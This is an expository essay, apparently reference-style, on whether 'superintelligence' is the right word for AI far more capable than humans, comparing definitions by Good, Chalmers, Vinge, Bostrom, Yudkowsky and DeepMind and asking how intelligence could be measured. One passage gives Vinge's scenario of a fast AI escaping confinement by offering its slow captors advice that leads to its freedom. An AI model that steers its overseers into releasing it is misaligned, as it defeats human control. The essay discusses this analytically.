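# Is "superintelligence" the right word for AI far more capable than humans?

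## The term, the three levels of AI and the question

Most writers use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, though they disagree about the exact definition. Technical and policy writers often call it "artificial superintelligence", or ASI. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". The philosopher David Chalmers later labelled three levels of AI as AI, AI+ and AI++.

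Whether "superintelligence" suits such a system is a separate question from whether anyone will build one. A person can expect these machines within a few years and still think the word misdescribes them. The dispute over the word is about what its definitions require, whether a system's abilities are enough to justify it, and what people come to believe about a machine when they hear it called superintelligent.

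### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, introduced his notation to tidy up an argument of Good's. Good had reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and that one a better one again. Chalmers wanted to set this out as premises and a conclusion, and for that he needed names for the stages:

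- AI is artificial intelligence "of human level or greater", which he spells out as at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence of greater than human level, which means more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, is AI of far greater than human level. His suggested mark is a lead over the most intelligent human at least as large as that person's lead over a mouse.

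The argument then has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence.

A little notation, which is not Chalmers's own, makes the conditions easier to compare. Write I(x) for the intelligence of x. A system s then qualifies as follows:

- AI: I(s) ≥ I(average human)
- AI+: I(s) > I(most intelligent human)
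- AI++: I(s) − I(most intelligent human) ≥ I(most intelligent human) − I(mouse)

Anything that is AI++ is also AI+ and AI. The term "AI" is much stricter here than in everyday speech, where people also use it for spam filters and chess programs that don't match an average human across the board. The comparator, meaning whoever the system has to match or surpass, also changes between levels. A machine as intelligent as a bright graduate would be AI, but it would be AI+ only if it surpassed the most intelligent person.

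The condition for AI++ also requires a different kind of comparison from the other two. To apply "AI" or "AI+", it is enough to know which of two minds is ahead, but "AI++" requires comparing the sizes of two gaps. The subtraction above is one way to read "as far beyond", and a ratio would be another.

Chalmers introduces the mouse comparison with "say", as an illustration, and has since worded it more loosely. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, AI++ is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans in general, rather than the most intelligent human, are beyond a mouse. In a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Chalmers speaks of systems that stand to us as we stand to a mouse, and adds, "That would be genuine superintelligence."

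The gap between human intelligence and superintelligence is very large, however one words the definition. The economist Robin Hanson objected that human intelligence is growing anyway, and cited the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers calculated that three centuries of this would add 90 points, putting the average person at roughly 190 on today's norms, and he still classed the result as AI+ at best.

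In the 2010 article, Chalmers sets the human baseline by current standards, so the bar does not rise if people later enhance their brains. For the purpose of his definitions, he counts a person with a brain implant as artificial. He also holds that a mind that only runs faster, with no other relevant change, is not more intelligent.

Chalmers did not insist firmly on the distinction between speed and intelligence. In the reply to his commentators, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be "many levels beyond us", as far as we are beyond dogs, if not mice. So speed and numbers might bring a system very close to AI++. He grants that it is hard to draw the boundary between a faster mind and a more intelligent one, and is content to let us stipulate which improvements count as "intelligence".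 Whether "superintelligence" applies to a very fast mind of ordinary quality is therefore partly for us to decide.

### The two assumptions

Chalmers acknowledges that the scheme assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. Without these assumptions, he says, the notion of an AI+ or an AI++ "does not even make sense".

The assumptions can fail separately. There may be no single property that deserves the name "intelligence". "Fit" covers strength, stamina and suppleness, so there may be no answer to whether a weightlifter is fitter than a gymnast, and "intelligent" could be similar. Or there may be a real property that ranks humans well enough, but no way to measure it in creatures or machines built very differently. Chalmers bases his argument on a stronger assumption than either of these, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every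 system. He calls this a simplification and then restates the argument without it.

He has some support for it. Many researchers on human intelligence accept a general factor, usually written *g*, that correlates with many different cognitive abilities. In answer to another critic, Chalmers also points to the common-sense view that intelligence increases from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein. Few would dispute that ordering, but it ranks animals with related nervous systems and overlapping needs, so it helps only modestly in deciding where software would rank.

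Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about, so a machine that scored very high on it would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure. His first point defends the argument's importance well but the scale less well, because it leaves open whether "more intelligent" describes a fact about minds in general or only a score on a list of human concerns.

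### What a functional account is

Chalmers's levels specify how intelligent a system must be to reach each one, but not what intelligence is. For that, many writers use a functional account, which counts a system as intelligent based on what it can do, regardless of what it is made of or whether it is conscious.

We can ask three questions about a chess program. The first is what it does, which is pick moves that win games. The second is how it does this, and programs differ a great deal. Alan Turing wrote one that followed a few simple rules of thumb and played rather badly. Later programs taught themselves from scratch and play superbly, in a style quite unlike a human player's. The third question is whether the program experiences anything, such as alarm at losing its queen. We can measure how well it plays without answering that. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use chess programs to make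 the point that a machine can pursue goals intelligently without being conscious.

A functional account defines chess skill only by what a program does. Two programs that work in completely different ways are equally good players if they get equally good results. Many everyday words can be defined by function too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), one might say that anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mouse trap. That definition would include cats, so some readers will feel that it is too broad. Many objections to functional accounts of intelligence similarly say that they include too much.

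The phrase should not be confused with functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to. Pain, roughly, is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. That definition mentions other inner states, so a functionalist cares how a system is organised internally, though not what it is made of. Behaviourism, an older view, tried to define mental states by outward dispositions alone, but had difficulty explaining how actors can behave as if in pain and feel none.

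A functional account of intelligence, in the sense that matters for "superintelligence", is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism in the evidence it uses, but its claims are much more modest than those of either theory. Chalmers adopts such an account when he uses behaviour alone to measure intelligence for the sake of his argument. Someone can accept this and still deny that pain or understanding is a matter of performance.

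A functional account also limits where the word applies. In the 2019 conversation that Brockman published, Chalmers gives as his working definition the "ability to fulfill your goals across a very wide range of goals". A chess program does poorly by that definition because it is narrow, not because it is made of silicon. Chalmers raises consciousness as a further question, and wonders whether advanced AI would bring wonderfully enhanced experience or "a mindless world without consciousness at all". His usage seems to allow for a world with superintelligence but no experience.

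### Three senses in which a label can be justified

People may mean different things when they call a label justified, and much of the argument about "superintelligence" goes wrong because they do not notice this difference.

People who call "superintelligence" the right word may mean that it is true of the thing under a stated definition. This truth test is often easy to pass, because whoever states the definition controls the result. In September 2026 President Trump told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A House bill from the same month would apply "artificial superintelligence" to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to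 The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A spam filter would plausibly count as superintelligence under the order, but plainly not under the bill.

They may instead mean that the label supports the inferences readers draw from it. A label can pass the truth test and fail this inference test. Suppose a shop advertises a pocket calculator as a "superhuman mathematician", and the small print defines a superhuman mathematician as anything that multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person. The advertisement is true by that definition, but a buyer who has not read the small print will expect help with proofs, or at least with word problems, which the calculator cannot give. Even a buyer who has read it may make the same mistake, because people still associate "mathematician" with its usual meaning after reading a new definition.

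The buyer's mistake is reasonable. People who multiply very well in their heads tend to be good at other things with numbers, so the inference usually works for people. Chalmers warns that correlations between abilities in humans need not hold in artificial systems. He expects intelligence, depending on how one measures it, to correlate well with some capacities, such as calculation, and less well with others, such as wisdom. The federal renaming invites a similar confusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, because scientists reserve the term for AI that outdoes people at every conceivable task.

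Finally, people may mean that the label is more useful to its users than the alternatives. This usefulness test is comparative, so a label that causes some false inferences could pass if every alternative caused more, and an accurate, harmless label could fail if a better one were available. The result can also vary with the user. "AI++" is short and free of flattery, and it suits philosophers who have the definition in front of them, but a newspaper reader wouldn't know what it meant. A capability profile, which lists a system's performance domain by domain, misleads hardly anyone but is too long for a headline.

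### What the evidence can settle

Published definitions matter most to the truth test, because without one there is nothing to check. They also determine what an informed reader can reasonably infer. For example, a reader can form expectations about an AI's ability in medicine if the definition covers nearly all domains, but not if it covers only one. The only thing definitions show about the word's usefulness is which distinctions writers have wanted a word for.

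Formal theory, the attempt to define intelligence as a mathematical quantity, can show whether a phrase like "far beyond the most intelligent human" has a definite meaning. If the phrase has none, the truth test has no answer. A theorem may also establish whether a high score on such a measure guarantees some further ability, which bears on inference. Formal theory has little bearing on usefulness unless someone can calculate the score for a real system.

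We can use philosophical argument to examine whether a system that meets every performance condition therefore deserves the word "intelligent", or whether the definition describes something other than intelligence. We can also use it to identify conclusions that performance alone could never support, perhaps about understanding or experience. It can help us see what praise or assumptions a label carries, but not measure how many readers the label misleads.

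Studies of readers are the most direct evidence of what people conclude from a word, and those that try several labels on similar readers also help show which label is most useful. They have no bearing on truth, because a label that everyone misunderstands may still be accurate. Tests of AI systems supply the other half of the inference test by showing whether readers' conclusions are correct. If a survey found that most people expect a "superintelligent" machine to give sound medical advice, only a test of the machine could show whether they were right. The same tests show whether a given system meets a stated definition. They also help in judging usefulness, because one word summarises a system's abilities well only if its scores rise and fall together.

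How companies, campaigners and governments use the word "superintelligence" shows which definitions they have committed to, what they want their audiences to infer, and whether sharing a word helps them understand one another. It is weak evidence that the word is useful to anyone else, since a word can spread because it sells products or wins votes, whether or not it helps readers.

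## How published definitions differ

Since the 1960s, researchers have been defining machines that far surpass humans at thinking, and no two of the main definitions set quite the same standard. They differ on which people the machine must outperform, at what tasks and by how much, and on whether faster thinking counts as greater intelligence.

### Good's machine and the origin of the word

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, depends on "all", because only that word guarantees that the machine is better than humans at designing machines. Later writers mostly weakened "all" to "practically every" or "virtually all". Under those definitions,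 a system could be far ahead of humans in nearly every field and still be a mediocre designer of AI.

Taken literally, though, "all" is too strong, because no machine could then be ultraintelligent. Many children can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could far surpass people at it.

The idea is older than Good's paper. In 1951, Turing warned that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

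Who coined "superintelligence" is unclear. Some press coverage credits the mathematician John von Neumann, but the evidence concerns the word "singularity". In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, as does Chalmers. Vinge adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge himself uses "superintelligence" in an aside without defining it, which suggests that he expected his readers to know the word.

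### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguishes two forms of superintelligence while arguing that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years in the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge calls this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind like ours faster, though he finds it hard to describe exactly. He compares it to running a dog's mind at very high speed, where a thousand years of a dog's experience would probably not lead to any human insight.

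The dog analogy shows that speed cannot make up for every deficiency, but it doesn't show that a very fast human mind would be limited in the same way. People can write down what they learn and build tools to extend their thinking, which dogs can't do. There may be a threshold of ability above which more time is enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the distinction more cautiously. In his *FAQ* (1998), which he posted to a mailing list that August, "weak superintelligence" is a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed, and "strong superintelligence" is also qualitatively superior. He repeats the point about the dog, but attributes the belief in a strong form to "some people" and warns that the distinction may not be clear-cut.

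### Bostrom's changing definition

Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he names social skills, wisdom in general and creativity in science. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", and it may or may not be conscious. He seems to have added the point about consciousness during revision, since the definition in an earlier version, Bostrom (1997), leaves open only the implementation.

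Bostrom also rules out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he says they "are not intellects" and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Under the 1998 wording, which mentions wisdom, anyone who learns that a machine is superintelligent can conclude by definition that it is wiser than the wisest people. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Bostrom, keeps wisdom and social skills on the list. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition drops the list, so whether wisdom counts depends on what we take the domains of interest to be. It also replaces "smarter" with "cognitive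 performance", which is closer to a purely functional account, and "the best human brains" with "humans".

The book also contains a second wording, which Wilks quotes. The comparison there is with the "best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". "Many" is much weaker than "virtually all", so a system with brilliant results in science, strategy and engineering but poor ones in several other areas might meet the second definition but not the first.

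Bostrom then divides superintelligence into three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does what people do, only faster. The wiki editor Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, condenses it to a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. To qualify, the group must vastly outperform any current collective intelligence, or any other current cognitive system, across many very general domains.
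- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and much more intelligent in kind, in the summary of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. How much each form helps depends on the task. Someone who thinks ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The post also points out that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

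Existing organisations show how the forms of superintelligence differ. According to *Are Corporations Superintelligent*, a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do, by splitting the job into human-sized pieces. But it will never write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires. It also doesn't count as a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom reserves that term for something far more powerful than today's groups.

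Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for instance, could use its extra time to design a better one. He can therefore treat all three as varieties of one thing, even though they are good at different tasks. But the argument is about what a system could eventually produce, so it doesn't establish what a "superintelligent" machine can do when it is first switched on.

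### Every domain, every group

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry on the reference site Arbital last updated in 2016, grades performance in a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or optimal. This allows for domains such as noughts and crosses, where no player can do better than never losing.

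Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman" differs from Vinge's "weak superhumanity". Yudkowsky means that the system has a small or unreliable lead, beating all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Vinge means a lead in speed, which could be enormous.

Yudkowsky adds two consequences that he thinks should almost always follow. One is that nobody can predict how the system's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but a person shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The system would already have allowed for that.

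The other consequence concerns plans. Let U measure how well an outcome serves the system's goals, let π₀ be a plan that someone predicts it will follow, and let π₁ be an alternative that a human has thought of. If, as far as we can see,

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀],

then the human's plan has the higher expected value by the system's own standards, and we should doubt that the system will follow π₀. It may not choose π₁ either, because it may have found something better still.

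Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence's estimates to be at least as good as those of any human individual or group. Beating every individual doesn't guarantee beating every group. A translator could be far faster than any other translator alive and still be slower than a thousand of them sharing the pages. An AI would have to beat individuals by a very large margin to beat groups too, and a "significant" margin may not be enough.

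*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a less demanding standard. It grades artificial general intelligence (AGI) from "emerging" to "superhuman". A general system reaches the top grade, labelled artificial superintelligence, when it outperforms 100 per cent of humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks. No particular margin is required, so a system that reliably beat the best person by a small amount would qualify. Morris and colleagues also judge a system by its capabilities, not its inner processes, so it need not be conscious.

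In *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard by comparing AI with whole organisations of experts instead of individuals. They informally describe ASI as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting protein structures, because each works in a single domain. As an illustration, they say the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology available in 2010, and should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

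The restriction to 2010 technology is there because people become more capable as their tools improve. In 1993, Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the work. Fixing the date of the tools keeps the standard from rising as AI improves.

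How much the tens of thousands of experts raise the bar depends on how much more a larger group of researchers can achieve. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concludes that extra scientists now achieve very little. Others reply that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The figure comes from the commenter's own unpublished count, so it is weak evidence, but the problem is real. Genewein and colleagues allow for it by comparing the machine with the best the group could hypothetically achieve, whether through all its members, a smaller team or one outstanding individual, so adding people can never lower the bar.

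They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had nothing to add to the system's thinking, they would still be needed to get results from it that people find worthwhile.

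All these definitions leave out whether the system acts on its own initiative. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes that central in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He understands AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and treats superintelligence as its highly superhuman version, able to supplant companies, nations or even civilisation as a whole. A brilliant system that acts only under close human direction would be a tool by his account, though it could be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definitions.

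### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Comparator | Margin | Breadth | Does speed count? | Is consciousness left open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | Far surpasses | All intellectual activities | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Vinge, weak | A human-equivalent mind | Much faster | Whatever that mind can do | Yes, it is the whole difference | Unclear |
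| Vinge, strong | A human-equivalent mind | "Profound", but unspecified | Unspecified | Not by itself | Unclear |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that person and a mouse | Intelligence overall | Not by itself | Yes |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | Not stated | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014, main wording | Humans | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | Yes, as one form | Yes |
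| Bostrom, speed form | A typical human mind | Much faster | Whatever that mind can do | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, collective form | Any current group or other cognitive system | Vastly outperforms | Many very general domains | It can help | Yes |
| Bostrom, quality form | A typical human mind | Much more intelligent in kind | Includes tasks people cannot do in practice | Not by itself | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans | Significant, unless already optimal | All cognitive domains | Not stated | Not mentioned |
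| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every individual human | Any | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Not stated | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts, for ten years, with 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Yes, but the results must also be better | Not mentioned |

Vinge's entries under consciousness are "unclear" because he writes of computers that are "awake" and networks that may "wake up", using quotation marks himself both times, without explaining how literally he means these words. None of the other definitions requires consciousness, so someone who calls a machine superintelligent in any of those senses makes no claim about whether it experiences anything.

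The definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. A system might meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, which sounds the hardest, just by producing enough good work. Chalmers's mouse comparison suggests a different standard. No number of mice, however well coordinated, could prove a theorem, so a mind as far above us as we are above mice would presumably have thoughts that no number of people could reach. But such a mind might be too slow to meet Genewein and colleagues' standard.

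### One system, twelve verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Faculty, which runs 50,000 copies of one program that work together well. Given equal time, each copy matches the best living specialist in almost any field, from topology to tax law, but never does better. Each copy also thinks a hundred times as fast as a person. Its one weakness is that it is no better than an average adult at reading and comforting people. Nobody knows whether Faculty is conscious.

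| Definition | Is Faculty superintelligent? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No | It is only average at one intellectual activity |
| Vinge, weak | Yes | It is at least a human-level mind, and much faster |
| Vinge, strong | No | Its lead over specialists comes only from speed and numbers |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | Given equal time, it is nowhere near a mouse-sized gap ahead of us |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | He names social skills as a required field |
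| Bostrom, 2014, main wording | Yes, if performance includes speed | "Virtually all" leaves room for one weak domain |
| Bostrom, speed form | Yes | Average social skills are enough |
| Bostrom, collective form | Probably | It can do the work of five million specialists |
| Bostrom, quality form | No | It does nothing that the best people could not do in time |
| Yudkowsky | No | It is par-human in one cognitive domain |
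| Morris and colleagues | Only if faster counts as better | The quality of its work merely ties with the best |
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes, on most tasks | It puts in ten times the experts' total work in a tenth of the time |

The last verdict rests on comparing 50,000 copies running at a hundred times human speed for one year with a rival group of 50,000 people working for a decade. The copies put in 5 million years of specialist work, and the people put in 500,000. Even if the problem doesn't divide up well, each copy has the equivalent of a hundred years to think about it, while each person has ten. There are two reasons for caution. Some problems depend on slow events in the world, such as the growth of a tumour, which fast thinking can't speed up. Copies of one program may also all miss an idea that at least one of 50,000 different people would find.

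Faculty passes what looks like the most demanding definition in the table but fails several older ones. With better social skills, it would no longer fail outright under Good's definition, Bostrom's 1998 definition or Yudkowsky's. Whether it passed would still depend on whether being faster counts as being "much smarter" or "better", which is unclear in all three. If it were slowed to human speed, it would no longer pass Vinge's weak form, Bostrom's speed form or the 2026 DeepMind standard.

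Even a single slow copy of Faculty would be remarkable, because nobody is the best in the world at both topology and tax law. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of artificial superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. In Chalmers's terms, one copy of Faculty would certainly be AI and could reasonably be called AI+. The case for AI+ is stronger if matching the top specialists in almost every field makes a mind more intelligent than any one of them.

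### What became of AI+ and AI++

Chalmers's article was widely read, but his notation spread much less widely. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the article, ran a symposium on it, and two books reprinted it in 2016, including the second edition of Susan Schneider's collection *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations.

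Some contributors to the symposium argued in Chalmers's terms. He counted seven of them as wholehearted sceptics about the singularity, and three of those examined his premises in detail. One, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argued that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, because a machine limited to what a standard computer can compute cannot create one that goes beyond those limits. Chalmers replied that intelligence and computational class are different things. Everything from a mouse to Einstein may belong to the same class, so that class could also include systems far more intelligent than us. The term AI++ was not clear enough on its own, since Bringsjord took it to mean a different class of machine, while Chalmers meant a large difference in intelligence as we ordinarily think of it.

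The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements may never add up to much. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, with gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2. Chalmers pointed out that he had already ruled this out. In the detailed version of the argument he numbers the generations, and stipulates that each must exceed the last by at least some fixed positive amount δ:

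I(AIₙ₊₁) − I(AIₙ) ≥ δ for every n.

That answers McDermott's point about the form of the argument, but the dispute is then whether real systems could keep improving by fixed steps.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece published by the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers had consistently refused in a talk to define AI++, AI+ or even AI. Chalmers's published article does define them, though only relative to human intelligence. Bringsjord kept using the notation despite his objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he wrote with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, restates the argument with AI, AI+ and AI++.

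Most writers outside philosophy used terms other than Chalmers's. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited him in 2012 but wrote about "machine superintelligence". Bostrom had contributed to the symposium, but his 2014 book made "superintelligence" the standard word. Genewein and colleagues cite Chalmers's article on the intelligence explosion, but their scale runs from AGI through ASI to "universal AI", a theoretical upper limit. A likely reason is that Chalmers's strict sense of plain "AI" conflicted with everyday usage, while "AGI" did not.

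"AI+" also has an unrelated meaning in China. The Chinese government announced an "AI+" initiative in 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines for it in August 2025. The plus sign means "added to", as it did in the government's earlier "Internet Plus" policy, and the aim is to spread AI through industry, science, public services and other sectors. A factory that installed a modest system for spotting faulty parts would be a small success for this policy, even though the system would fall far short of what Chalmers means by AI+. Anyone who now uses his term outside philosophy would have to explain which meaning they intend.

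### Whether the definitions define intelligence

A survey of definitions can show how writers use "superintelligence", but not whether the systems they describe would be intelligent. Even if the writers all agreed, they could be wrong, just as English speakers were wrong for a long time to call whales fish.

Several of the definitions rely on an idea of intelligence that they don't state. Bostrom begins with "an intellect", and he excludes companies partly because they are not intellects. Companies' poor results in some fields don't show that they aren't intellects, so he must have some further idea of what an intellect is. Muehlhauser and Salamon state their idea explicitly. They equate intelligence with the power to bring about what one prefers, across many domains, divided by the resources used, so the more intelligent of two equally successful agents is the one that needed less computation.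 Genewein and colleagues appeal to the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. These are substantive proposals about what intelligence is, and they could be wrong even if everyone adopted them.

Chalmers is the most open about leaving aside whether such systems are really intelligent. He stipulates that behaviour is the measure, and remarks that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". He can leave that question open because his argument is about the systems' effects, but someone who defends "superintelligence" as the right word for them has to address whether they are intelligent.

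## Whether "far greater than human" can be measured

Nearly every definition of superintelligence requires a large lead over humans, with wording such as "far surpass", "much smarter" or "greatly exceeds". A ranking can show that one mind is ahead of another, but showing that it is far ahead requires a scale on which the size of the gap is meaningful, and it isn't obvious that intelligence has one.

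### What kind of scale the word needs

Some scales only rank things. Geologists put corundum at 9 on the Mohs scale of hardness and diamond at 10 because diamond scratches corundum, but they could just as correctly have chosen 9 and 50. The Celsius scale also measures differences, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Ratios make sense on scales where zero means none of the thing being measured. Weight is one, so a 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one.

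Chalmers's AI++ needs a scale with meaningful differences or ratios, since it compares two gaps.

IQ mainly measures how rare a performance is, so it is a poor scale for intelligence far greater than human. Test designers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. The average IQ of 190 that Chalmers projected after three more centuries of rising scores is six standard deviations above today's average, a level that about one person in a billion would reach. An IQ of 1,000 would be so rare that no population could include an example, and it wouldn't tell us how well a machine with that score thinks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reject IQ for machines for a similar reason. IQ places an individual within a group, and the group of machines will keep changing as technology improves.

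### The mouse comparison in numbers

If a mouse scores 1 on some measure of intelligence and the most intelligent human scores 100, the human is 99 points ahead, and a machine as far ahead of the human would need 199. But the human's score is also 100 times the mouse's, and a machine with the same ratio to the human would need 10,000. Chalmers's phrase therefore allows two standards, the higher about fifty times the lower.

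The answer also depends on which measure we start with. The table below shows the comparison for three measures, with each answer converted back into points on the original measure.

| Measure | Mouse | Best human | Needed for AI++, by subtraction | Needed for AI++, by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Original score plus 100 | 101 | 200 | 199 | About 296 |
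| Logarithm of the original score | 0 | 2 | 10,000 | No answer, since the mouse scores 0 |

All three measures rank every creature in the same order, so we can't find out which is right just by observing who outperforms whom. A ranking alone also can't distinguish AI++ from AI+, because we can change the distances between scores without changing the order. If we left every score up to 100 alone and counted each point above 100 as 99 points, a machine that barely beats the best human, with a score of 101, would now score 199 and qualify as AI++. We could also demote a machine by squeezing the scores above 100 together.

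Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 300 and 400. These steps are equal, as his argument requires. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.30, 2.48 and 2.60, so the steps shrink and eventually fall below any minimum we set. He therefore admits only measures that agree with our intuitive ones well enough for the conclusion to mean what people take it to mean.

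Chalmers also suggests treating each improvement as a ratio and requiring AI++ to have a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th would pass that mark. This deals with the worry that endless improvements might never add up to much. But it needs a measure with a true zero, and Chalmers adds that the chosen multiple on that measure must amount to something we could reasonably count as superintelligence. Judging whether it does depends on intuition again. Most people are sure that humans are more intelligent than mice, but few have any firm idea whether the cleverest person is 100 or 100,000 times as intelligent as a mouse.

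### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter sought an absolute measure of intelligence that would apply to any system. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time, while 0 and 2 each win a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

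An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which amounts to a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules, including rules with an element of chance, and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward we should expect the agent to collect in that environment.
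- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

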